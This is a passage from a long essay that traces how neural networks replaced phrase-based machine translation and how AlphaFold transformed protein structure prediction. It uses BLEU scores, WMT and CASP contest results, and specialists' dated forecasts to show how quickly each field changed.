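The program tried many ways of splitting the sentence and arranging the pieces, then output the highest-scoring version. Engineers chose the weights λ by testing which values worked best on a sample of translated text, and added terms to the score when they helped.

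Each part of a phrase-based system processed only a few words at a time. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016), a lecture by the Edinburgh researcher Rico Sennrich, shows how this led to an error in translating a German sentence. The sentence said that Federal Reserve officials reversed some cuts, but the German verb for "to reverse" splits in two, and its halves were at opposite ends of the clause. Edinburgh's phrase-based system gave the opposite meaning, "the Fed representatives made these cuts". Its neural system translated the verb correctly but attributed the decision to "FedEx officials".

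### A score with known faults, and slow progress by it

Researchers usually measured progress with BLEU, a score that Salim Roukos and his colleagues at IBM invented around 2002. It compares a program's output with a human reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and p₃ and p₄ the same for three and four words. Then

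BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. A shorter output lowers B, so a program cannot gain by leaving out hard words. People normally compute the score over a whole test set and multiply it by 100.

The reference for the two translations above was "A year later, Fed officials reversed those cuts." Counting punctuation marks as words, the neural output matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four, for a BLEU score of 66. The phrase-based output matches 7 of 11, 4 of 10, 2 of 9 and 1 of 8, and scores 29. But an output identical to the reference except for "approved" in place of "reversed" would also score 66, even though its meaning would be wrong.

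Roukos knew about this weakness. In *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, he said the inventors had expected a better measure to replace BLEU within three to five years. BLEU was still in wide use fifteen years later.

BLEU is also an unfair way to compare different kinds of systems. In the 2016 round of WMT, the field's annual contest, a rule-based program from the company PROMT scored 22.3 on English-to-Russian translation, against 26.0 for Edinburgh's neural system. Human judges nevertheless ranked PROMT's program first by a wide margin.

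With those warnings, Sennrich's chart of Edinburgh's systems gives a fair picture of the years before neural translation. On one fixed English–German test, the group's phrase-based system scored 20.3 in 2013, 20.9 in 2014, 20.8 in 2015 and 21.5 in 2016. Its syntax-based system, which was also statistical but used sentence structure, went from 19.4 to 22.1. The group's best score rose by about 0.6 points a year. In 2016 its neural system scored 24.7, 2.6 points above the best of the others, or roughly four years of progress at the old rate. That jump is a discontinuity, though the evidence for it comes from one language pair and an imperfect score.

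Machine translation improved slowly before 2015. For a 2014 paper on whether it was getting better over time, Yvette Graham and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate translations by the best systems of 2007 and 2012, each on its own, on a 100-point scale. Across seven European language pairs, the average gain was ten points in five years. Someone extending that trend in 2014 would have expected small, steady gains and been wrong within two years.

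### One network instead of many parts

*Neural Network Models*, an annotated bibliography of the field, lists a 1991 speech translation system that used neural networks and two 1997 papers with models quite similar to those that later replaced phrase-based systems. Researchers dropped the approach because they lacked the computing power. From 2006, some groups used small networks to help a phrase-based system choose among its candidate translations.

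In 2014 teams at Google and at the University of Montreal trained a single network to do the whole job. One half, the encoder, reads the source sentence and turns it into numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time. In the first versions the encoder squeezed the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and quality fell as sentences got longer. The Montreal group's remedy, later that year, was attention:

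1. The encoder reads the sentence forwards and backwards, and stores a separate list of numbers hⱼ for each source word j.
2. Before writing output word i, a small network compares the decoder's current state with every hⱼ. It turns the results into weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. The decoder receives the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, in which the most relevant source words count most.
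4. From cᵢ, its own state and the word it has just written, it gives a probability to every word it knows.

The program keeps the ten or so most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one. Each word depends on the whole source sentence and the translation so far, so the network could connect the two halves of that German verb. Training adjusts all the parts together, so nobody has to tune a separate reordering model.

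Two practical problems remained. Computing a probability for every word limited the vocabulary to around 50,000, which left out names and long German compounds. Researchers at Edinburgh addressed this by splitting words into subword units, frequent fragments that the software finds by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pieces. The footballer's name Elabdellaoui becomes six fragments, which the network can copy one by one. The other problem was that phrase-based systems could learn from untranslated text through their language models, while the networks needed sentence pairs. Back-translation creates these pairs by using a second system to translate ordinary target-language text into the source language. The machine-translated source sentences are clumsy, but the network learns to produce the target sentences, which people wrote. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for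 WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that these methods and some smaller changes raised the team's scores by between 4.3 and 11.2 BLEU points over its own baselines.

### From one team to nearly everyone

In the WMT contest of those years, teams' systems translated the same news articles, and researchers from the competing groups ranked the anonymous outputs. The organisers treated systems as tied if the rankings could not separate them. Judges agreed with one another only moderately, but their rankings yielded more than half a million pairwise comparisons each year.

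The first competitive fully neural entry came from Montreal in 2015. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee et al., 2015) reports 68 submitted systems, and the Montreal network entered five of the ten language directions. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee et al., 2016) reports 102 submissions, of which about fourteen were fully neural, including eight from Edinburgh.

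| Direction | Best fully neural entry, 2015 | Best fully neural entry, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | Tied 1st | 1st |
| German–English | Tied 6th | 1st |
| Czech–English | Tied 3rd | 1st |
| English–Czech | 4th | 1st |
| Finnish–English | 10th | None |
| English–Finnish | None | Tied 1st |
| English–Romanian | Not in contest | Tied 1st |
| Romanian–English | Not in contest | Tied 1st |
| Russian–English | None | Tied 1st |
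| English–Russian | None | Tied 2nd |

The 2016 contest also covered Turkish in both directions. No neural system entered there, and anonymous online services won.

Neural systems therefore matched phrase-based ones in September 2015, in one translation direction, and overtook them in August 2016. Kyunghyun Cho, a member of the Montreal team, later recalled 2015 as the first year Google's service did no better than the academic systems. But in that year's results table, online services, which the organisers did not identify, came first or tied for first in six of the ten directions.

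Between the two contests, in December 2015, a Stanford neural system won the English–German part of IWSLT, a contest on translating recorded talks. Sennrich summarises a later analysis by Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues, who counted the changes a human had to make to correct each system's output. The best phrase-based system's output needed 28.3 insertions, deletions and substitutions per hundred words, and the neural system's needed 21.7. Corrections to word order fell from 3.5 to 1.5. This is probably better evidence than BLEU, since it measures the work needed to correct a translation.

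By September 2017 the change was nearly complete. The proceedings of the *Second Conference on Machine Translation* (2017) contain 26 papers describing text-translation systems that teams had entered. Ten have "neural" in their titles, several others describe neural systems without using the word in the title, and one describes a rule-based system. Philipp Koehn, a leading developer of phrase-based translation, wrote that year that almost all the entries were neural.

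Google had announced its switch on 27 September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, put the reduction in translation errors at 55% to 85% for several major language pairs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the accompanying technical report, gives 60% overall. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the percentages are the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new one closed. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and humans 5.50, which Google counted as an 87% reduction in errors. The test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which suited the new system because it ignored the rest of the page. Le and Schuster acknowledged this limitation and said the system also sometimes dropped words or got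 names wrong.

Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization also reported large deployments in 2016, and in August 2017 Facebook said it had moved entirely to neural translation. Google's service came about two years after the first attention paper.

### What specialists said while it was happening

Google's 2014 paper, "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks", reported that a simple and barely optimised network had beaten a phrase-based baseline on English to French, and predicted that further work would probably improve it a lot. That was correct, although the baseline was not the best system available, and the winner of that year's contest still scored about two BLEU points more than the network. The Montreal group's "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" named rare words as the main remaining problem, and Edinburgh published its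 subword method for handling them within a year. Neither the Google paper nor the Montreal paper predicted when neural systems would overtake phrase-based ones.

Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who was then president of the field's main scholarly association, was more guarded. In an essay published in December 2015, he described deep learning as a tsunami hitting the conferences on language processing. But he wrote that it had not cut errors in higher-level language tasks by the 25% or 50% seen in speech and image recognition, and that it might well never do so. Nine months later Google reported a 60% cut in translation errors. On this evidence Manning's doubt was wrong. It is also surprising, because he co-authored the Stanford system that won IWSLT that same December and so knew the evidence well. Roukos was still saying in 2017 that the gains in translation were smaller than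 those in speech and images and that "the jury is still out".

Koehn's forecast is the most useful because he listed specific defects and said how long they would take to fix. In *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*, a company blog post from late 2016, he called neural translation "another step up the ladder" and warned that talk of imminent near-human quality was misleading. He wrote that the networks had small vocabularies, needed a lot of data, adapted poorly to a customer's specialised text, and took weeks to train on expensive chips. Nobody could trace why they had made a mistake. He expected research to solve most of these problems, at least partly, in one to three years.

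His own group's entries suggest the same. *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2016* (Ding, Duh, Koehn and colleagues, 2016) describes phrase-based and syntax-based systems for all twelve translation directions, with neural networks only as components. From Czech to English, the phrase-based system came second to Edinburgh's neural network. A team's choice of what to work on for a year is better evidence of its expectations than an interview, and in early 2016 a strong team was still relying on the established methods.

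A year later Koehn measured the weaknesses. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on the same data and compared them on six points:

- Unfamiliar subject matter. A neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 BLEU on legal text, against 10.2 for the phrase-based one. Asked to translate the German for "Look around you", a network trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls."
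- Small training sets. With 0.4 million words of English–Spanish data, the network scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The lines crossed at about 15 million words, and with 386 million the network led by 31.1 to 28.4.
- Rare words. Here the network was ahead on words it had never seen, with 60.1% right against 53.2%, but it still struggled with rare verbs.
- Long sentences. The phrase-based system won once a sentence passed about 60 subword units, because the network stopped too early.
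- Word alignment. The attention weights did not reliably show which source word an output word came from.
- Search. Considering more candidate translations eventually made the network's output worse.

None of the six weaknesses stopped neural systems from replacing phrase-based ones, which shows that an accurate list of weaknesses is a poor guide to timing. The largest customers translated news and web pages between languages with plenty of data, where neural systems were already ahead. The list was more useful for predicting where phrase-based systems would survive longest.

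Koehn's forecast of one to three years has held up fairly well. Subword units had already largely removed the vocabulary limit. In 2019 Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a carefully tuned network could beat a phrase-based system with far less data than Koehn and Knowles had needed. Fluent sentences unrelated to the source became rarer but did not disappear, and the networks stayed as opaque as Koehn had feared. He underestimated the speed of adoption, calling training costs the "biggest hurdle" to large-scale commercial use when Google had already paid them.

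His caution about human quality was also sound, at least for a while. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators on news. Other researchers then re-examined the test sentences, some of which had been translated into Chinese from English. The system tied with the human translators on those but did worse than them on sentences originally written in Chinese.

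Some outsiders looked further ahead. Victor Mair, a professor of Chinese at the University of Pennsylvania, told Communications of the ACM that there were probably "some things they will never get right". He did not say which things, so his prediction cannot be checked. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University said that systems would benefit from knowledge of linguistics and should not have to learn all of it on their own. That was reasonable in 2017, and preprocessing did help with languages such as Arabic, but the most successful later systems had even less linguistics built in.

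### The second replacement

Dedicated neural translators were the best systems for about eight years. Their successors are general language models, which are trained to predict the next word in all kinds of text and can translate on request. Koehn's 2016 list was about fixing dedicated translators, as was most of the field's research for years afterwards.

The first strong sign that a general language model could rival dedicated translation systems came in May 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training text was overwhelmingly English. Given a few dozen example translations, it roughly matched the best dedicated systems from French, German and Romanian into English. It was far worse at translating out of English, scoring a BLEU of 29.7 from English to German, against 41.2 for the best dedicated system. GPT-3 had not been trained to translate, which was a reason for optimism. That turned out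 to be a better argument than the reasonable sceptical view that its results were a by-product of good English.

The subtitles of the WMT organisers' yearly findings show how opinion moved. In 2023 the organisers described large language models as "here but not quite there yet", although OpenAI's GPT-4 was already among the strongest systems. In 2024 they wrote that the era of these models had arrived but that translation was not solved. That year Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model they had added for comparison, came first or tied for first in nine of eleven language pairs. In 2025 they called for an end to testing on easy texts, since the usual news articles no longer separated the best systems well. Large language models therefore overtook specialised translation systems in 2024, four years after the first strong sign, compared with two years for phrase-based translation.

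Google first relied heavily on a general model for languages with little training data, which was unexpected because Koehn and Knowles had found neural systems weakest there. In June 2024 it added 110 languages to Google Translate with the help of its PaLM 2 model, which could use what it had learned from related languages. In December 2025 it began using its Gemini models for translations between English and some twenty major languages. These models can also handle Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, because they have learned the relative sizes of boxes and pens from text.

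## Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2026: AlphaFold and what the field expected

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Each chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap. Finding the shape requires an experiment, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein or imaging frozen copies of it in an electron microscope, and can take months or years. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unravelled protein can refold without help, so the sequence must contain enough information to determine the shape. Biologists have wanted a program that predicts the shape from the sequence ever since.

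Such a program faces the same two obstacles that kept the chess approach from working in Go. There are far too many possible shapes to check. Even if each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3⁹⁹ possible shapes, or about 10⁴⁷. Candidates are also hard to score, because the correct fold is only slightly more stable than many wrong ones, and a small error in the calculated energy can rank a wrong one first.

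### One blind test since 1994

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a protein structure prediction contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to finish an experimental structure pass the protein's sequence to the organisers, who publish it. Competing groups submit predicted structures before the experimental one becomes public. Independent assessors then compare the two without knowing who made which prediction. The 2018 round, CASP13, drew 98 groups from 21 countries and more than 57,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIII*).

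The organisers divide the targets by difficulty. Template-based targets have a relative in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of known structures. Free-modelling targets have no relative there that a sequence search can find, and most arguments about "solving" the problem were about these targets.

The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

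A program lays the model over the real structure as closely as it can. P₁ is then the percentage of residues (amino acids in the chain) whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (Å) of its true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues sit about 3.8 Å apart. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. A model with 40% of its residues within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 96% within 8 Å scores 69, the average of the four percentages.

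A random model has a GDT_TS between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the model's chain follows the right overall path, and above about 75, many atomic details are also right. Biologists outside the contest more often quote the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared error in position. A single loose end can raise the RMSD sharply. If 99 residues are 1 Å off and the last is 30 Å off, the RMSD is 3.2 Å, although GDT_TS is 99.

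### Templates, fragments and contacts

Three methods shared the field before neural networks, and most strong groups mixed them.

Template modelling finds a protein in the PDB with a similar sequence, aligns the two sequences, copies the backbone where they match and builds the missing loops. It works well when the PDB contains a close relative. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) listed among the highlights of the 2006 contest that models had improved on what the single best template could give.

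Fragment assembly can predict a protein's structure without the known structure of a related protein. The best-known program, Rosetta, came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. It cuts the sequence into short overlapping windows and collects, for each window, pieces of known structures with similar local sequences. Starting from a stretched-out chain, it swaps in random pieces and scores each result with an energy function that its designers built from physics and from statistics of known proteins. It keeps the swaps that improve the score and occasionally one that doesn't, which helps it escape dead ends. The laboratory's paper *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* reports a rare success from 2004, when Rosetta came within 1.5 Å RMSD of a small protein's crystal structure.

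The third method uses evolutionary evidence. Related proteins in different species keep roughly the same shape while their sequences drift apart. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can line up hundreds of related sequences and predict that positions that vary together are in contact. For a long time only about 20% of the most confident predictions on hard targets were right, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C vary together without touching. From about 2011 several academic groups used statistical models that considered all pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. By the 2016 contest the best group's precision had reached 47%. The method needed at least several hundred related sequences, which many proteins do not have.

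### What specialists expected before 2018

Dated forecasts from before 2018 are scarce, so the expectations have to come from what people argued, worked on and paid for.

In 2005 *Science* included whether anyone could predict how proteins fold in a list of 125 big unanswered questions. The same year, Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the Protein Data Bank already held a similar fold for practically every protein with a single compact unit, so better software for finding the right template could in principle solve the problem. They were partly right, because known structures did turn out to contain enough information. But the archive was about five times larger by the time AlphaFold 2 was trained on it, and AlphaFold 2 did not depend on finding a template.

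Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the 2018 round with his own neural network, plotted the winners' scores on free-modelling targets in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). The scores were basically flat for about ten years before 2012, so anyone who extended the trend that year would have forecast no progress. They barely moved in 2014 and rose substantially only in 2016, when improved contact predictions took effect.

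Specialists' methods show that they took a separate folding stage for granted. Nearly all of them predicted contacts and then passed these to an elaborate folding program such as Rosetta or Zhang's I-TASSER. AlQuraishi met resistance largely because his network skipped that stage and went directly from sequence to structure. The large drug companies, which had the most to gain from solving the problem, had by his account spent virtually nothing on prediction methods.

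The one good early sign came from Jinbo Xu's group, which in 2016 treated the table of all residue pairs as an image and trained a deep neural network to mark the contacts in it, much as others trained networks to label photographs. Two years later, a few weeks before the CASP13 results, Xu published a version that predicted distances instead of contacts. Some competitors expected it to win, and hardly any of them seem to have been thinking about DeepMind.

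### AlphaFold at CASP13

After its work on Go, DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018 with about ten researchers, most of them machine learning specialists. Its system, AlphaFold, began with an alignment of related sequences, as its rivals' systems did.

Contact predictors gave a yes or no for each pair of residues, where yes meant closer than 8 Å. AlphaFold's network gave each pair a probability for every one of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22 Å. The program then turned these probabilities into an energy:

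energy of a pair at distance d = −ln [P(d) / P₀(d)]

P(d) is the network's probability for that distance, and P₀(d) is the reference probability that a similar network gives without the sequence as input. Suppose the reference for some distance is 5%. If AlphaFold's network gives it 40%, the pair contributes −ln 8, or about −2.1, which favors placing the two residues at that distance. If the network gives it 1%, the pair contributes +1.6, which disfavors it. AlphaFold added up the contributions of all the pairs and a conventional physical term, then adjusted the chain step by step to lower the total.

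Rosetta's energy function had to serve every protein, and it had so many local minima that Rosetta needed a lot of random searching. AlphaFold built a separate function for each protein, smooth enough to minimize by simple gradient descent. This also surprised DeepMind's team, which had started with fragment assembly and found only halfway through the contest that gradient descent worked just as well.

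AlphaFold won by a wide margin on the free-modelling targets. DeepMind's paper in *Nature* reported good overall shapes for 24 of 43 protein sections, against 14 for the next best method. AlQuraishi estimated that the advance since 2016 was about 1.8 times the recent average gain between contests. Zhang's group came second, improved by almost exactly the usual amount, and was not far behind AlphaFold when the easier targets were included.

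Learned models had overtaken the engineered systems on hard targets by December 2018, and the progress did not come from one company alone. The best precision for predicted contacts had risen to 70%, with several groups close together, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attributed the improvement to deep neural networks. Zhang's runner-up also used learned contacts but kept I-TASSER for the folding.

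### A forecast for 2022, and what happened in 2020

In the same post, AlQuraishi projected his curve forward, with AlphaFold's result included. He wrote that if the trend continued, mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs", meaning in 2022. People could then call the problem of predicting the chain's overall path solved.

He hedged this, saying he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Waiting for more data would not help, because laboratories were not producing new structures any faster. Progress also looked much worse on a stricter version of the score that rewards fine detail. He thought people had left the meeting a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

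At the next contest, CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind reported a median of 87 on free-modelling targets for its new system, AlphaFold 2. A median can differ from a mean when a few targets go badly, but this is close to the level AlQuraishi had named, and four years of progress on his trend line had taken two. His line already included the jump from the first AlphaFold. At the slower pace of 2012 to 2016, the same gain would have taken five to seven years, depending on how steeply one draws the line. That is a discontinuity by any reasonable measure. He gave no probability, so his forecast cannot be given a Brier score.

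The caveats were literally correct. AlphaFold 2 was a new design and did not depend on a large increase in known protein structures, but the breakthrough came immediately.

His forecast was much further off on detail. He reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that the median score across all targets was 92.4. AlphaFold 2 gave the best model for 88 of 97 targets, while its predecessor had done so for about a third. Its median backbone RMSD was 1.6 Å, whereas he had expected 4 Å by 2022. It scored near 90 on some proteins for which the next best method produced nonsense, with scores around 20. Only five of 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those were parts of larger complexes, which the program could not take into account, and the experimental structures for the other two came from NMR, a technique that often captures floppy proteins.

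He now wrote that in 2018 he had expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and might have thought them impossible without simulating the physics. He had never published that view, but his memory of it is probably honest, because hindsight bias would have moved it closer to what happened and he moved it further away. If it is accurate, his forecast was seven to nine years too late for the details and two years too late for the general shape. When readers on Twitter credited him with foreseeing the result, he told them that he "most certainly had not!"

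### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind's talk at CASP14 was short on detail, and AlQuraishi had to guess at the method. The paper and the code came out in July 2021. The program works in four steps:

1. Two tables. The alignment representation has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of residues, and holds what the network has worked out so far about how they sit relative to each other. Known structures of relatives can go into it as well.
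2. Exchange. In 48 successive blocks the network passes information between the tables, mostly by attention, the mechanism that the translation networks used. Columns that vary together change the pair table, and the pair table changes which parts of the alignment carry weight. The network also revises the entry for residues i and j by looking at every third residue k. If i and k are 5 Å apart, and so are k and j, then i and j can be at most 10 Å apart.
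3. Structure. The structure module treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms. All the triangles start at the same point, and over eight rounds the module shifts and turns them into place, then adds the side chains. Its arithmetic gives the same shape whichever way the protein happens to face.
4. Repetition. The program feeds its own output back to the beginning, normally three times, and attaches a confidence score to each residue.

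AlphaFold 2 is trained end to end, which means that training compares the finished three-dimensional structure with the experimental one and adjusts every earlier stage of the system. The first AlphaFold's network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure did the folding, so training could not correct a mistake that appeared only in the folded chain. Distances predicted separately may also fit no possible three-dimensional shape, a problem AlphaFold 2 avoids because its network must produce a shape that can exist. DeepMind also added about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure to the training data, using an earlier version's most confident predictions as the answers.

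### "Solved", and those who disagreed

AlQuraishi wrote that many academics at the 2018 meeting first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and finally belittled the result slightly by crediting Google's money. There was much less of this in 2020. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and most attendees seem to have agreed. One panellist said it felt like a child leaving home.

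Andrei Lupas, a biologist at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen who helped to assess the contest, told *Nature* that AlphaFold 2's model had given his group a structure in half an hour after they had spent a decade trying to solve it. In DeepMind's announcement, Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of the ribosome, said that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Like Google's "ten years" for Go, this remark was made after the event and appeared in the winner's own publicity. The only written forecast with a date was off by two years, and even AlQuraishi's private expectation was off by less than a decade.

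The doubters had several different complaints:

- Some people unfamiliar with CASP suspected that the program had merely memorised its training data. The contest answers most of this, since nobody had published the target structures, and the organisers found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.
- Others thought the models too rough. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, published a blog post under the title "No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding", partly because drug design needs finer accuracy. One response on Twitter was to call back when the error reached 0.2 Å. AlQuraishi replied that many uses in biology get by with 3 or 4 Å.
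- The most durable objection was about the word "folding". AlphaFold 2 predicts the end state of a chain. It does not describe how the chain gets there, which other shapes it takes, or what happens when it binds to something.

AlQuraishi agreed with the last objection but still used the word "solved". He meant that researchers now knew a solution was possible and that most of the remaining cases, such as complexes, needed effort rather than a new idea. Later contests tested this forecast.

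### Outsiders with computers, or the last step of shared work

There are two popular explanations of why DeepMind won, and each has good evidence behind it.

One explanation is that the field was slow. AlphaFold's team of about ten people beat dozens of academic groups, whose researchers numbered in the low hundreds. AlQuraishi blamed the way academics worked. Because careers depended on CASP, groups kept their discoveries to themselves for two years at a time. In 2018 Xu had the better predictions and Zhang had the better folding program, and together they might have rivalled AlphaFold, but neither knew what the other had. University laboratories also employed almost no professional software engineers.

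The other explanation is that DeepMind finished work that was nearly done. Experimentalists, mostly with public funding, had added about 170,000 structures to the PDB. Academics, including AlQuraishi and a separate group that built NEMO, had found the link between evolution and residue contacts and introduced deep networks on residue pairs and even end-to-end training. CASP provided a clear target and a trustworthy score.

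The second explanation fits the 2018 result better. AlphaFold was ahead by about one contest, or two years, and AlQuraishi thought that without it the field might have reached the same level in 2020 by combining Xu's and Zhang's advances. He credited about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas and half to engineering, and expected academics to catch up fairly quickly. Baker's laboratory published a similar system, trRosetta, before the next contest.

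That explanation does not fit 2020 nearly as well. By then everyone had seen the first AlphaFold, yet the runner-up had reached only about the level AlQuraishi had expected of the field in 2022. The published end-to-end systems had performed poorly because they used much less evolutionary information, and nobody else had found a way to combine end-to-end learning with more of it.

Computing power mattered less to AlphaFold 2's success than DeepMind's link to Google suggests. DeepMind compared the hardware for training it to between 100 and 200 GPUs running for a few weeks. That is a lot for one university group, but a national supercomputing centre or any large drug company could have provided it. Stronger evidence is that by July 2021 Baker's university laboratory had released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The laboratory had learned that the problem could be solved,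 and roughly how, from little more than the outline DeepMind gave at the contest about eight months earlier.

AlQuraishi put most weight on the particular people in the team, and then on how they worked. They spent years working full time towards one goal, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the contest abstract. That kind of advantage is hard for a forecaster to see from outside, and a plot of GDT_TS does not show it.

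### From CASP15 to CASP17

Adoption was very quick. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted structures, and a year later it held more than 200 million. Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, whose half was for protein design. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported an even larger open atlas, made with a system called ESMFold2.

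Competitors in CASP switched as well. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, but most of the leading entries used its code. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that by the 2024 round, CASP16, the great majority of methods contained some version of AlphaFold. Template modelling and fragment assembly have more or less disappeared as separate methods for single proteins.

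Scores for single proteins have stopped rising, probably because they cannot go much higher. The median was above 90 in 2020, improved slightly in 2022 and hardly changed in 2024. Most of the remaining differences between predicted and experimental structures are about as large as the experimental error. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' paper, reports that the contestants did not miss any folds. Models are now good enough that one assessor used them to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. Predictions are still most likely to be wrong for very large proteins.

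Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly in 2022, after people extended AlphaFold 2 to handle them. Yet Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Complexes of an antibody and the protein it binds are especially difficult. An antibody and a virus protein, for example, have not evolved together for long, so the sequence alignments contain no evidence of which residues touch.

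DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the network learns to restore known structures whose atoms have been displaced at random. To make a prediction, it starts with randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Each run gives one possible structure, so users often generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

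For small molecules, such as most drugs, AlphaFold 3 beat every competing group at CASP16 as well as a standard docking program, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged that a chemist would find about half the predictions good enough. Predictions of how strongly a molecule binds were poor. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which means it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Giving contestants the real structures did not help.

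RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, is the clearest failure. Almost every prediction was poor unless somebody had already solved a related structure, and learned models did no better than traditional ones. The organisers mainly blame a shortage of examples, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Predictions for proteins and RNA that switch between shapes were also poor. Ten CASP16 targets had several distinct shapes, and contestants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy only once.

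Older methods still contribute on these difficult problems. The group with the best antibody results generated starting positions with physics-based docking and refined them with AlphaFold, although its predictions for three of the eight targets were still poor. The best RNA group also combined a physics-based method with a learned one.

Human experts matter less than they did, at least during the prediction itself. For much of CASP's history, people working by hand beat automatic servers, but at CASP16 the best single entry for individual proteins was a server. The groups that outperformed plain AlphaFold did so by choosing better sets of related sequences, modelling parts of a chain instead of all of it, and generating thousands of candidates. Methods are still weak at picking the best candidate for complexes.

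The organisers designed CASP17, the 2026 contest, around AlphaFold 3's weaknesses. In their call for targets, they told laboratories that a protein probably isn't hard enough if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. Models continued to improve after AlphaFold 3. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* (2026), from the hosting company Tamarind Bio, compares AlphaFold 3's published success rate of 47.9% on 172 antibody interfaces with 71.1% for ESMFold2 and 76.1% for OpenDDE, both open models.

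CASP17's results came out in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, listed first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin in categories including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their answers. The report gave ranks without scores, so it does not show how much predictions in the difficult categories have improved since 2024.

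### Forecasts about what would stay hard

AlQuraishi was better at predicting what would remain difficult than at predicting the breakthrough. The table marks the other forecasts in his two posts that can be checked against the results of later contests.

| Made | Forecast | Evidence since | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Predicting a protein without using its relatives could be 20 years away | Organisers still listed weak evolutionary information as a critical weakness in 2026 | Too early to say |
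| 2020 | Complexes would be easier than single proteins had been | Very large gain by 2022, but only about half at high accuracy in 2024 | Partly right |
| 2020 | The shortage of known complexes would probably not be a serious obstacle | Organisers suspected in 2025 that lack of data was holding some categories back | Doubtful |
| 2020 | DeepMind would not crack the binding of small molecules in full generality | AlphaFold 3 was adequate about half the time, on fairly easy targets | Right so far |
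| 2020 | No comparable advance within five years on how proteins fold | Even predicting a few alternative shapes was mostly failing in 2024 | Right |

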